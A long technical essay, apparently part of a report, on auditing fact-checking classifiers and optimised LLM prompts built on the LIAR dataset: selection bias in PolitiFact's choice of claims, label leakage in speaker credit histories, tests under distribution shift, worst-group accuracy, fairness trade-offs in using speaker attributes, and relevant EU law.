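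The way fact-checkers choose claims can directly affect how a source attribute relates to the verdict. For example, they have little reason to check an anonymous social media post unless it looks wrong. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) left such posts out of a PolitiFact dataset because nearly all had been rated fake. LIAR keeps them, with "Facebook posts" as the speaker. It lists 2,185 statements with no party, and a classifier could learn that a missing party suggests a false claim. That rule would work badly on ordinary Facebook posts, most of which nobody would think to check.

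### Equally honest groups with unequal records

Selection can make two groups look different when they are not. Suppose two job groups each make 1,000 statements, 20% of them false. PolitiFact checks 10% of the false statements from each group, but it checks 5% of the true statements from group A and only 2% of those from group B, perhaps because group B's true statements are rarely newsworthy.

| | Group A | Group B |
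|---|---|---|
| False statements made | 200 | 200 |
| True statements made | 800 | 800 |
| False statements checked | 20 | 20 |
| True statements checked | 40 | 16 |
| Share false in the dataset | 33% | 56% |

Group B looks much less honest, although the groups are identical and every rating is correct. In general, if PolitiFact checks a share $s_F$ of a group's false statements and $s_T$ of its true ones,

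$$\text{odds of false in the dataset}=\text{real odds of false}\times\frac{s_F}{s_T}$$

The checking ratio, $s_F/s_T$, is 2 for group A and 5 for group B. If it were the same for both groups, the dataset would still exaggerate how common false statements are, but the odds of one group relative to the other would be correct. The spurious correlation comes entirely from the difference between the two ratios.

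A test set held out from the same 96 statements doesn't reveal the problem. Calling all 96 true gives an accuracy of 58%, while calling group A's statements true and group B's false gives 62.5%, so a prompt search that selects for accuracy would keep a clause about job title. On a random sample of what both groups said, calling everything true would be 80% accurate and the job-title rule only 50%.

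Selection can also hide real differences. If only 9% of group B's statements were false and the checking rates stayed the same, 33% of its statements in the dataset would be false, the same share as for group A.

Something like this seems to happen in France. Louis-Sidois (2025), in *Investigating the Political Unbiasedness of Fact-Checkers*, compared the country's six main general-interest fact-checkers, each part of a media outlet. These fact-checkers were less likely to check people and groups that shared their outlet's leaning, and when they did, they were more likely to pick statements they then rated correct.

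### The dispute over party

Party is the attribute with the most evidence and the most argument about selection. Republicans do worse than Democrats in every published tally here. For Smart Politics (2011), political scientist Eric Ostermeier counted PolitiFact's ratings of current and former officeholders over 13 months. The site had checked 191 Republican and 179 Democratic statements, and rated 39% of the Republican ones false or worse, against 12% of the Democratic ones. Poynter's *Study* reports that George Mason University's Center for Media and Public Affairs found a similar gap in 100 checks from President Obama's second term. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois (2025), in *Why Us and not Them?*, found a gap from 2009 to 2013, and Adair told the Harvard Gazette (2024) of one from 2016 to 2021.

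The last column of the table shows how many times larger the checking ratio would have to be for Republicans if the parties were equally honest and selection explained the whole gap. In the example with two job groups, this figure is 2.5.

| Tally | Counted as false | Republicans | Democrats | Difference in checking ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Politics, 2010–11 | false or worse | 39% | 12% | 4.5 times |
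| Andreottola and Louis-Sidois, 2009–13 | half true or worse | 69% | 56% | 1.7 times |
| Poynter, 2013 | false or worse | 32% | 11% | 3.8 times |
| Harvard Gazette, 2016–21 | false, by Adair's count | 55% | 31% | 2.7 times |

Adair's explanation is that Republicans lie more often. PolitiFact had earlier declined to draw such conclusions from its ratings, and Adair wrote in 2013 that its staff were "journalists, not social scientists". But in 2009 he had compared a politician's ratings to a "batting average". Unlike a batting average, which covers all of a player's official at-bats, PolitiFact's ratings cover only the statements it picked.

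Ostermeier thought the gap might come from how PolitiFact chose statements to check. Critics replied that he had no evidence of false Democratic statements that PolitiFact had ignored. MinnPost (2011) similarly argued that proving bias would require showing that the site pursued Republican claims while passing over similar Democratic ones.

PolitiFact's editor, Holan (2018), has since written in *PolitiFact is not biased* that the site doesn't care which party a claim comes from, but tends to check more statements from people or parties who make a series of inaccurate ones. This habit could widen an existing gap, because if the staff then look mainly for further errors, the checking ratio rises for anyone with a poor record.

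Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, counted PolitiFact's checks of every member of Congress from 2018 to 2021, including members it did not check. Leaders received about two more checks a year than other members, and 20% of members accounted for 90% of all checks. After adjustment for prominence and other factors, Republicans received 0.03 more checks a year than Democrats, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.16. Greene and colleagues conclude that the selection of whom to check is unlikely to bias measures built from fact-checks towards one party.

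That conclusion goes too far, because the number of checks doesn't show which statements PolitiFact picked. If group B in the example had made 1,667 statements instead of 1,000, both groups would have had 60 checks, but their shares of false statements would still have been 33% and 56%.

*Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (Wack, Duskin and Hodel, 2024) comes closer to measuring a checking rate, because it starts from a list of rumours that other researchers compiled without regard to fact-checks. The list had 135 false, misleading or unsupported stories about the 2022 US midterm elections. Fact-checkers had covered 52% of the right-leaning stories and 21% of the left-leaning ones.

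The gap shrank once the researchers allowed for the type of claim. Fact-checkers covered all 9 stories about improbable results but only 6 of the 32 about people being kept from voting. There were only 19 left-leaning stories, and the fact-checks came from many organisations. More importantly, this is only half of the checking ratio. Nobody has measured the other half, which is how often fact-checkers examine each party's true statements.

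Andreottola and Louis-Sidois approached the question with a game-theory model. In it, a neutral fact-checker who only wants to catch falsehoods concentrates on whichever party has more of them, and that party becomes more careful until both have equal shares of falsehoods. Unequal shares therefore imply some bias, but its direction is unclear. The fact-checker may strongly favour Democrats, or may slightly prefer catching Democrats, which makes Democrats more careful. The model assumes that politicians respond strategically to scrutiny and that the fact-checker does not pick more doubtful claims from one side than from the other, as critics suspect fact-checkers do.

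Graves argues that extreme records are still informative. PolitiFact had rated 59 statements by the Republican Michele Bachmann and found 60% of them false or worse, compared with 28% of all statements in LIAR. If PolitiFact were five times as likely to check a false statement as any other, regardless of the speaker, her real rate would be 23% and the average would be 7%. Her record would be meaningless only if PolitiFact had selected her statements very differently from other people's.

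The gap in the ratings is well established, but there is less agreement about its cause, and both explanations may be partly right. An auditor therefore can't assume either that a speaker's party will predict falsehood in statements PolitiFact didn't select or that it won't.

Even with party removed from the record, a classifier can get some information about it from the statement itself. Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, studied 35,014 statements checked by PolitiFact and Snopes. False statements were 88.1% more likely than true ones to mention Democratic politicians and 26.5% less likely to mention Republican ones. These figures describe the people mentioned, not the speakers, but politicians often attack the other side, so the people a statement mentions give some indication of the speaker's party.

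### The leak in the credit history

LIAR's counts of a speaker's past ratings, which Wang calls the credit history, leak the label because they include the current statement's rating, even though they look like the best evidence of credibility in the dataset.

For a speaker with only one statement, the counts reveal the label. *Assessing the Effectiveness of GPT-3 in Detecting False Political Statements* (Buchholz, 2023) quotes Roberto Alonzo, a Texas Democrat, as saying that Latinos now make up the majority of the state's population. The label is "false", and his counts are four zeros and a one. The paper lists the one under "half true", but its column names are probably in the wrong order. The one is the second count, which is for "false" in the order that *Sentimental LIAR* (2020) gives, and this matches the label. LIAR has no count for "true", so five zeros would reveal that label.

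Longer records also leak information about the label. If a speaker's record shows zero "pants on fire" ratings, the current statement can't have that rating, because it would have been counted.

Wang tells users to subtract the current statement from the counts, which is necessary but may not be enough. Suppose a speaker has 20 statements, 10 of them false, and every row starts from the same totals. After subtraction, the rows for the false statements have a "false" count of 9, and the other rows have a count of 10. A model that can recognise the speaker could learn to infer the label from that difference. The totals would also include ratings from after the statement was made. Counting only ratings published before each statement's date avoids both problems.

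The inputs used in the prompt searches don't include credit history, so this leak can't explain the gains of ProTeGi or BO-LLM. It matters for older claims that speaker information helps on LIAR.

### What speaker information added in 2017

Wang trained a small neural network to assign one of the six ratings, first from the statement alone and then with other fields added. These were the accuracies:

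| Input | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Most common rating every time | 0.204 | 0.208 |
| Statement alone | 0.260 | 0.270 |
| Statement and job | 0.270 | 0.258 |
| Statement and state | 0.246 | 0.256 |
| Statement and party | 0.259 | 0.248 |
| Statement and credit history | 0.246 | 0.241 |
| Statement and all other fields | 0.247 | 0.274 |

Wang's table gives little support for the paper's conclusion that combining the statement with the other fields can bring significant improvements. Using all the fields raised test accuracy by 0.004 over the statement alone, or about five of 1,283 statements, and lowered validation accuracy. Adding job title raised accuracy on one set and lowered it on the other. Each test score has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, and Wang reports no significance test of the added fields. The networks with extra fields were also trained for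 only half as many passes over the data as the network that used the statement alone.

The score of 0.241 with the credit history is oddly low given the leak, since a model that could use the unadjusted counts should have done much better. Either Wang subtracted the current statement from the counts, or the network failed to learn from them.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Buchholz trained a version of GPT-3 on the statements alone, and it scored 0.295, higher than Wang's network did with every field. Buchholz also acknowledges that the original training data for such a model may have included PolitiFact's rulings.

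Later research found speakers' records more useful. According to *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, two studies, from 2017 and 2019, found that the credit history improved performance significantly while most other speaker information didn't. This is plausible, because a record of past accuracy should be better evidence than a job title. But a gain from the credit-history counts is convincing only if the researchers excluded the statement being classified from them, and even then it may come from how PolitiFact selects statements. PolitiFact may have checked a speaker's few controversial falsehoods but not their many true statements.

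*A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) uses the counts to set prior beliefs about claims. This is a natural use of Bayes' rule, but if the counts include the label of the claim being judged, the prior already contains the answer.

### Measuring what the attributes add

An auditor can start with an attribute-only baseline, a simple classifier that predicts the label from job title, state and party alone. If it does no better than always guessing the more common label, the attributes probably carry little information about the label. If it does better, something in how the data was produced links speakers to labels. A combination of job and state can identify one person, so the classifier may just be learning individual speakers' records. The auditor should therefore also test it on speakers who weren't in its training data.

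Accuracy alone can miss a real association. In the tally for 2009 to 2013, 69% of Republican statements and 56% of Democratic ones counted as false. The best guess is "false" for both parties, so knowing the party doesn't improve accuracy, although it changes the probability that a statement is false. The auditor should therefore score the predicted probabilities as well as the verdicts.

The next step is to find out what the attributes add to the content. The auditor trains one classifier on the statements alone and another on the statements and attributes, then compares them on $N$ held-out statements:

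$$\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\log P(y_i\mid c_i,a_i)-\log P(y_i\mid c_i)\bigr]$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label, $c_i$ the content of statement $i$ and $a_i$ its speaker's attributes. A positive $\Delta$ means that the attributes raised the classifier's probability for the correct label on average.

For a language model, there is a cheaper version that requires no retraining. The auditor gets the model's probability that each statement is false from the statement alone, converts it to log-odds $z_i$, and fits

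$$\log\frac{P(F)}{P(T)}=\alpha+\beta z_i+\gamma a_i$$

where $a_i$ is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. The number $e^{\gamma}$ is how many times higher the odds of "false" are for that group once the model's judgement of the content is taken into account. Suppose it is 2.5 without $z_i$ and 1.2 with it. Then the statements already contained most of what the attribute had to offer. If the model remembers PolitiFact's rulings, however, $z_i$ will be better than any honest judgement of content, and the attribute will seem less useful than it would be for new claims.

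All these comparisons use statements that PolitiFact selected, so the differences they show could come from honesty or from how often statements are checked. If the auditor knew the checking rates, he or she could correct for them by weighting each statement by one divided by its chance of being checked. In the example with two job groups, each false statement would get a weight of 10, and each true one a weight of 20 in group A or 50 in group B. Both groups would then have 200 false statements and 800 true ones, as they do in reality.

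Nobody knows these rates for PolitiFact. Greene and colleagues suggest that fact-checkers document which statements they considered and check claims from a random sample of representatives. Rating a random sample of each group's statements, including unremarkable ones, would provide the missing comparison. Until then, the auditor can calculate how unequal the checking would have to be to produce an attribute's whole association with the label, as in the table of partisan tallies. The auditor can then judge whether such a difference is plausible.

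## Testing the prompt where the correlation differs

Nobody knows how often PolitiFact checks each group's true and false statements, so an auditor can't correct for selection in LIAR. But the auditor can run the prompt on statements where job title or party predicts the label differently than in LIAR. If the clause about the speaker helps only because of how PolitiFact picked LIAR's statements, it should help less on these.

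A random split can't test the prompt where the correlation differs, because both halves have the same correlation, as in the example with two equally honest job groups. A larger test set gives a more precise score but has the same problem.

The test data can come from new speakers, later years, another fact-checker's ratings, or a version of LIAR rebalanced to remove the correlation. Before testing the prompt on new data, the auditor should train the attribute-only baseline on LIAR and run it on the new data. If job title, state and party predict the labels as well as they did on LIAR, the correlation hasn't changed, and the test can't expose a spurious cue.

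### Speakers the search hasn't seen

Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) showed in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* that a random split can overstate how well a model classifies articles from unfamiliar websites. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on news articles from 2018, each labelled with the reliability rating of its website. With a random split, it classified 96.9% of test articles correctly. When no website appeared in both the training and the test data, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

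The researchers then shuffled the ratings among the websites, so that they no longer meant anything, and went back to the random split. RoBERTa still scored 95.0%, which it could only do by recognising the websites. The 80.4% is an average over five splits, which ranged from below 60% to above 90%. The model did better on websites that resembled training websites with the same label.

Other fields have had mixed results with this kind of test. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an audit of programs that recognise emotions in speech, reports 92% accuracy on a ten-speaker dataset with a random split and 54% with unseen speakers, though the stricter test also normalised the recordings differently. In *WAXAL* (2026), speech-recognition models for 13 African languages kept over 94% of their improvement from training when tested on speakers who were not in the training data.

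The drop would probably be smaller for a prompt like BO-LLM's. In the news data, recognising the website was enough to know the label, but PolitiFact rates each statement separately. A prompt of a few sentences also has no room to list speakers and their records. It can contain a rule about a whole group, such as distrusting state representatives, and that rule will work equally well on new state representatives if PolitiFact selects their statements in the same way. A test with new speakers can therefore expose reliance on particular people, but not reliance on a spurious correlation with their job.

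A speaker who is absent from the selection set may still appear in the model's training data, as Ted Cruz surely does. For a stricter test, the auditor could use politicians who first took office after the model's training data ends.

### Later years and other fact-checkers

Testing on later statements is easy to arrange, but the correlation may differ too little in them. Zhou and colleagues tested their 2018 models on articles from each month of 2019 and found no clear decline in performance. In *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) compared several kinds of change in a large collection of news articles, including new years, events, topics and publishers. Their model had particular difficulty with unfamiliar classes of publisher, while differences between years mattered less than they had expected. If PolitiFact still selects statements as it did before 2016, a spurious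 cue created by that selection will also work on its newer statements.

Testing on another fact-checker's data can reveal a correlation peculiar to PolitiFact. However, fact-checkers share some habits, such as skipping claims that are obviously true, so a cue can pass this test and still fail on ordinary political speech. Data from another country differs more, but the speakers have no US state or party, and their job titles may have no American equivalent. If the auditor has to leave these fields blank, the test no longer measures how the prompt uses them.

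Classifiers trained on LIAR have transferred poorly, even without information about the speaker. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* tested a RoBERTa model trained on LIAR on the four-label English part of CT-FAN-22. The model scored 47.5%, compared with 54.7% for the best earlier classifier trained on that dataset and 67.8% for GPT-4 without training on it. On PolitiFact's newer statements, GPT-4 did worst on those that people had classed as impossible to judge without context, as one would expect. RoBERTa did best on them, which suggests that it relied on patterns in LIAR's wording rather than facts, and that removing the speaker doesn't remove every spurious cue.

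### Removing the correlation from LIAR

The auditor can also break the link between job title and label without collecting new data. Suppose LIAR contained these 200 statements:

| Invented counts | Governors | State representatives |
|---|---|---|
| True | 70 | 30 |
| False | 30 | 70 |

A classifier that ignores the statements and calls governors' claims true and state representatives' claims false is right on 140 of the 200, or 70%. The auditor then randomly drops statements until each combination of job title and label has 30. The same classifier is now right on 60 of the remaining 120, or 50%. Shuffling the attributes would also break the link between job title and label, but dropping statements keeps each remaining statement with its real speaker.

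Dropping statements wastes data. The auditor can get the same result, on average, by calculating accuracy separately in each cell and averaging the four figures with equal weight. The separate figures are useful too. In *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025), as in much research on spurious cues, a group is a combination of attribute and label, like "true statements by governors". Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group:

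$$A_{\text{worst}}=\min_g A_g$$

Here is an invented result for two versions of a prompt, which differ only in the clause about the speaker:

| | Statements | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, governor | 70 | 60% | 80% |
| False, governor | 30 | 60% | 40% |
| True, state representative | 30 | 60% | 30% |
| False, state representative | 70 | 60% | 80% |
| All statements | 200 | 60% | 66.5% |
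| Four groups, equal weight | | 60% | 57.5% |
| Worst group | | 60% | 30% |

The clause raises overall accuracy by 6.5 points, so a search would keep it. But it also raises the error rate on true statements by state representatives from 40% to 70%. Overall accuracy still rises because the two groups that fit the pattern have the most weight in it. BO-LLM's accuracy also rose by 6.5 points when its prompt first named job title, state and party. Ballew and colleagues don't report accuracy by group, so readers can't tell whether that change also increased errors for some groups.

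These figures also show where the clause would be worth having. Let $r$ be the share of statements that fit the pattern, meaning true ones from governors and false ones from state representatives. With equal numbers of statements in the two groups that don't fit, accuracy with the clause is

$$A(r)=0.80\,r+0.35\,(1-r)$$

This gives an accuracy of 66.5% when $r$ is 0.7, as in the table. Accuracy is higher with the clause than without it (60%) only if $r$ is more than about 0.56. If the pattern reverses, so that $r$ is 0.3, accuracy drops to 48.5%.

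*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) also measures the gap between overall and worst-group accuracy, and treats a small gap as a sign of robustness. In the example, the gap grows from 0 to 36.5 points. But a classifier that is equally bad in every group also has no gap, so the auditor should report worst-group accuracy too.

Measured accuracy is noisy in small groups, so the lowest measured accuracy tends to underestimate the true lowest accuracy. If four groups each had 30 statements and a true accuracy of 60%, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 51%. Splitting the statements by job, state, party and label together would leave many groups with only one or two statements, so the auditor has to combine categories, ideally before looking at the results.

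Another limit of a rebalanced test is that it removes the correlation between job title and label, whatever its cause. If governors really are more accurate, the clause uses real evidence, but it will still lose its advantage, just as it would if PolitiFact's selection had created the pattern. A loss on rebalanced data therefore shows that the gain depended on the correlation, but not that the correlation is spurious.

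### How well optimised prompts transfer

In *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether prompts optimised on one dataset work on another. They optimised prompts for GPT-3.5 on 16 datasets and tried them on other datasets for the same kind of task.

| Task | Tested on | Prompts found elsewhere | Prompts found on that dataset |
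|---|---|---|---|
| Judging customer reviews | Yelp | 69.1 (found on Flipkart) | 79.7 |
| Questions about a text | answers that are phrases | 20.1 (found on numerical answers) | 63.1 |
| Logical inference | ANLI | 45.4 (found on MNLI) | 46.0 |
| Everyday knowledge | SocialIQA | 79.9 (found on OpenbookQA) | 75.6 |

The scores are accuracies, except for the questions about a text, which are scored by F1. The very large drop on those questions may simply mean that a prompt optimised on numerical answers tends to produce numbers. In the last row, the prompts optimised on a different dataset did better than those optimised on the same one, which Li and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of the OpenbookQA questions. Changing the dataset can therefore hurt a prompt badly, slightly or not at all.

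More recent searches have similar problems. In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe "prompt distributional overfitting", in which a prompt improves on the data used for the search while the gap between how it performs on that data and on shifted data widens. They note that such a prompt can still do well on held-out examples from the original source. They optimised prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and on school mathematics problems, then tested them on puzzles with five or seven objects and on two other mathematics datasets, using four models.

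One of the methods compared is TextGrad, which, like ProTeGi, rewrites prompts from critiques. Its prompts scored below a fixed prompt for step-by-step reasoning in 14 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, above it in 7 and equal to it in 3. However, the tests changed both the dataset and the model that had run the prompts during the search, so the losses could come from either change.

Moving a prompt to another model while keeping the dataset is a separate test, and its results vary too. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, 31 of 49 such moves raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and 2 made no difference. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model lowered accuracy on five of the seven others. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested every pairing of 11 models on ANLI and found an average loss of 1.4%. Prompts in *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) usually still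 helped on two new models, but by less than on the original one.

*Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) reports a more positive result for questions about images. On one model, prompts from three other models outperformed the prompt TextGrad had optimised for that model. The paper takes this as evidence against overfitting to either the model or the dataset. The result supports only the claim about the model, because the benchmarks stayed the same. If job title predicts the label in LIAR, a clause about job title may work on every model tested on LIAR and still fail on other datasets.

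Success on several datasets doesn't prove that a prompt's wording is relevant. Batorski and colleagues searched for a single irrelevant prompt for each model, scoring candidates on examples from all seven of their benchmarks. For the largest model, this prompt averaged 73.3%, slightly more than irrelevant prompts found separately for each benchmark did.

The chess benchmark also includes a test closer to actual use. Three models whose accuracy on puzzles had improved significantly played up to ten moves against a strong chess program from ten starting positions. The optimised prompts did not significantly reduce the average severity of the models' mistakes. A lie-detection prompt that improves results on LIAR might similarly fail to help on a whole debate.

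None of these experiments compared a prompt with and without a clause about the speaker, so they don't show whether BO-LLM's clause would transfer.

### Comparing the two drops

A prompt can lose accuracy on new data for reasons unrelated to the speaker. For example, the model may have memorised PolitiFact rulings, which would raise its score on LIAR but not on claims outside its training data. The newer statements in *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* start just after most of GPT-4's training data ends, but a more recent model may have been trained on PolitiFact's rulings on them too.

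New datasets may also define the labels differently. Verhoeven and colleagues found that some misinformation datasets include satire and propaganda while others leave them out, and that some take their labels from volunteers instead of experts. The cutoff between true and false also affects accuracy. When *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* asked GPT-4 to rate LIAR's statements from 0 to 100, counting scores above 50 as true gave 64.9% accuracy. Moving the cutoff to 71, the best value on a separate validation set, raised accuracy to 68.2%.

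The balance of labels can have a larger effect. Most of the newer PolitiFact statements have low ratings, so any clause that makes the model answer "false" more often is likely to raise accuracy on them, even if it has nothing to do with the speaker. The auditor should therefore give true and false statements equal weight in both datasets.

Finally, a real signal can change. If governors used to be unusually accurate but their successors are not, a clause telling the model to distrust governors less was once justified but would fail on later statements. PolitiFact's selection of statements would not have caused this failure.

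To separate the effect of the clause from the general difficulty of the new data, the auditor runs the prompt with and without the clause on both datasets. The extra drop is the drop with the clause minus the drop without it. The calculation is the same as for shuffled attributes, with new statements in place of the shuffled records. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue for this kind of comparison in *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*. They ask how the result would change if the prompt changed and the question stayed the same, since a prompt can look good only because researchers tried it on easy questions.

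| Invented accuracies | LIAR | New statements | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the clause | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| With the clause | 66% | 55% | 11 points |
| Gain from the clause | 6 points | 1 point | 5 points |

The full prompt's score drops by 11 points and the score without the job-title clause drops by 6, so only the other 5 points are evidence of a spurious cue. If both versions had dropped by 11 points, there would be no such evidence. An auditor who tested only the full prompt might attribute all 11 points to the speaker's job title.

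An extra drop could still come from a real signal that has changed. To check, the auditor can vary the selection and the period separately. For example, a random sample of political statements from 2007 to 2016 would cover roughly the same years as LIAR without PolitiFact's selection of claims. If the clause also fails there, a change over time can't explain the failure. Most of these statements would have no published ruling that the model could have memorised, but someone would have to fact-check them all.

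Like the comparison with shuffled attributes, this one needs about 1,250 statements from each dataset to detect an extra drop of 5 points. The newer PolitiFact collection is larger than that, but only 294 of its statements have one of the three highest ratings. If the true and false classes get equal weight, the collection is as informative as about 1,000 evenly balanced statements, which is slightly too few.

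## Deciding whether a predictive attribute may be used

Suppose a clause about job title has passed every test so far. The gain in accuracy is real, the clause caused it, and a random sample of political statements confirms that state representatives say false things more often than governors. Using job title will catch more falsehoods, but it will also label more of representatives' true statements as false, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

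### Two honest politicians

In this invented example, governors and state representatives each make 1,000 statements. Of these, 20% of the governors' statements and 40% of the representatives' are false. The classifier compares each statement with what it knows, and the statement comes out as suspicious, unclear or sound. The frequencies are the same for both groups:

| | Suspicious | Unclear | Sound |
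|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| True statements | 10% | 15% | 75% |

If the classifier ignores job title, it estimates a 46% chance that an unclear statement is false, so it labels the statement true. If it uses job title, the estimate is 33% for a governor and 57% for a representative, so it labels every unclear statement by a representative false and still labels those by governors true.

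| | Governors | Representatives, title ignored | Representatives, title used |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements caught | 120 of 200 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| True statements called false | 80 of 800 (10%) | 60 of 600 (10%) | 150 of 600 (25%) |
| "False" verdicts that are right | 60% | 80% | 71% |

Overall accuracy rises from 81% to 82.5%. The middle row gives the false-positive rate, the share of true statements that the classifier labels false. Suppose a governor and a representative each make 100 true statements that look like other true ones. The classifier would label about 10 of the governor's statements false and about 25 of the representative's. Fifteen of those 25 errors are due only to the job title, that is, to what other representatives have said.

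### Why the rates can't all match

Ignoring job title makes the false-positive rates equal, but a "false" verdict is then correct 60% of the time for governors and 80% for representatives.

This conflict follows from arithmetic. Let $b$ be the share of a group's statements that are false, $R$ the share of those that the classifier catches, and $P$ the share of its "false" verdicts that are right. Out of all the group's statements, the classifier rightly calls a share $bR$ false and wrongly calls a share $(1-b)\,\mathrm{FPR}$ false. The ratio of these shares is $P/(1-P)$, so

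$$\mathrm{FPR}=R\times\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{1-P}{P}$$

The middle factor is 1/4 for governors and 2/3 for representatives. If a developer wants a false-positive rate of 10% and a $P$ of 60% in both groups, $R$ must differ between them. The classifier would have to catch 60% of the governors' falsehoods but only 22.5% of the representatives'. A developer could do this only by deliberately letting most of the representatives' falsehoods through.

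Even that isn't possible if "true" verdicts also have to mean the same thing in both groups. With $m$ for the share of "true" verdicts that are wrong,

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{(1-P)(b-m)}{(P-m)(1-b)}$$

For fixed $P$ and $m$, the false-positive rate rises with $b$, so the group with more false statements has the higher rate unless every "false" verdict is right. For example, if "false" verdicts are right 70% of the time and "true" verdicts 90% of the time in both groups, the false-positive rate is about 6% for governors and 25% for representatives.

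Counterfactual swaps hide this conflict because they run the same statements under both values of the attribute. Chalehchaleh and colleagues compared error rates between male and female versions of job titles and found differences of at most 2.81 percentage points. But in their data, 41.4% of statements by speakers whose original title was neutral were false, compared with 57.3% for speakers with a female title such as "chairwoman". The second figure comes from only 110 statements, all selected by PolitiFact. Still, the gap shows that a model can treat the two versions of a title almost equally and have quite different error rates for the real speakers.

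### Arguments over using the speaker

One position is that a fact-checker shouldn't discard useful information. In the example, ignoring job title lets 120 more falsehoods through, harming the people who believe them.

However, using job title also labels 90 more true statements as false. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, but a fact-checker may consider one worse than the other. If wrongly calling a true statement false is $k$ times as bad as missing a falsehood, using job title is worthwhile only when $120>90k$, so $k$ must be below 1.33. Wrongly calling true statements false does seem to cause harm. Chalehchaleh and colleagues cite research in which AI fact-checks that mislabelled true headlines reduced people's belief in them.

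Even when job title is the only evidence left about an unclear statement, the classifier doesn't have to use it, because it can give no verdict. In the example, leaving out the 390 unclear statements makes the remaining verdicts right 88% of the time, and the false-positive rate stays at 10% for both groups. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* tested a similar option with GPT-4, which could answer 0.5 instead of 0 or 1 when it was uncertain or lacked context. Excluding those answers improved results by 14 percentage points on LIAR and 8 on the newer PolitiFact statements. Few fact-checkers have to rule on everything, but those that do can't use this option.

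Another position is that judging a person's word by their group membership is wrong in itself. The philosopher Miranda Fricker's 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice* uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases in which a hearer gives someone's word too little credit because of prejudice about that person's identity. One example is the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which disbelieves Tom Robinson because he is Black. AlDahoul and Zaki apply the term to AI systems that doubt a claim because of who says it.

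That is a broader use than Fricker's. One could object that an accurate statistic about state representatives isn't a prejudice, and that they aren't a group whose word people have traditionally dismissed. So the classifier's treatment of an honest representative may be unfair without being the wrong that Fricker describes.

But the honest representative gets the same 15 extra "false" verdicts whether the statistic is accurate or not. The model in a real prompt search has no such statistic, only associations from its training text, which may well include prejudices. The charge of testimonial injustice therefore seems strongest for attributes like gender, national origin or a low-status job, where prejudice is common and the speaker may have little chance to reply. It seems weaker for a senator, who can respond publicly.

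One compromise is to allow a speaker's own record but not group attributes. People have some control over their records, and a politician who stops making false claims will eventually have a better one. Records already affect AI models' ratings. In AlDahoul and Zaki's positive control, two earlier false posts raised the commercial models' 0–100 ratings of how likely a claim was to be false by 1.3 to 7.0 points.

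Speakers' individual records can contain a group difference if PolitiFact selects statements differently for different groups. New speakers have no record, and if the classifier uses the average for their job or party instead, it is using the group attribute again. Even a fairly compiled record is a generalisation from a speaker's other statements, and it can be wrong about the one being classified.

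The case for using group attributes in published verdicts looks weak as long as the classifier can decline to judge. An individual's record is easier to defend, but only if whoever compiled it checked everyone in a comparable way. There is a better case for using source attributes to choose which claims a fact-checker should review, since a mistake there wastes the fact-checker's time but doesn't publicly accuse anyone. Even so, extra checking can gradually worsen the record of a group that is no less honest than others.

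### When identity changes the answer

In hate-speech moderation, a post's meaning can depend on who wrote it. Members of a marginalised group sometimes reclaim a slur and use among themselves a word that is an insult from an outsider. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (Davidson, 2025) gave models a hate-speech policy and simulated posts that varied in their slurs, the user's demographics and other details. The larger, more advanced models made decisions close to those of 1,854 human participants. A related audit of OpenAI's GPT-4o, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, found that its decisions matched people's particularly well on reclaimed slurs.

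A moderation model may be right to change its verdict on a post when only the poster's identity changes, but two different verdicts on the same claim about business closures can't both be right. Moderation models still need testing for unjustified changes. *Who Speaks Matters*, by Malik, Sharma and colleagues, tested for them by adding explicit and implicit markers of the speaker's ethnicity to the input.

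Fact-checking has a milder version of the same issue. Some statements, like the one about bank bailouts, make no clear claim until we know who is speaking. We can accept using the speaker's identity to interpret a statement, but not to decide how far to believe it.

In hiring, a previous job title can be both legitimate evidence and a proxy for something a screening tool should ignore. Ten years as an accountant is evidence of the skill an employer hiring accountants has to judge, and a tool that ignored it would be of little use. But a title like "chairwoman" also reveals gender, which the employer has no good reason to use.

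### The law in late 2026

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include political opinions, ethnic origin and health (National Law Review). An organisation needs a specific exception to process such data. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, which would normally include a senator's party. This exception is much harder to apply to an ordinary user whose party a model has predicted from old posts. Job title and home state aren't special categories, but they are still personal data when they concern an identifiable person.

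The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to the law firm Cooley, they now apply to stand-alone hiring systems from December 2, 2027. Fact-checking isn't on the Act's high-risk list. The closest entry covers systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, which isn't the purpose of an ordinary fact-checker.

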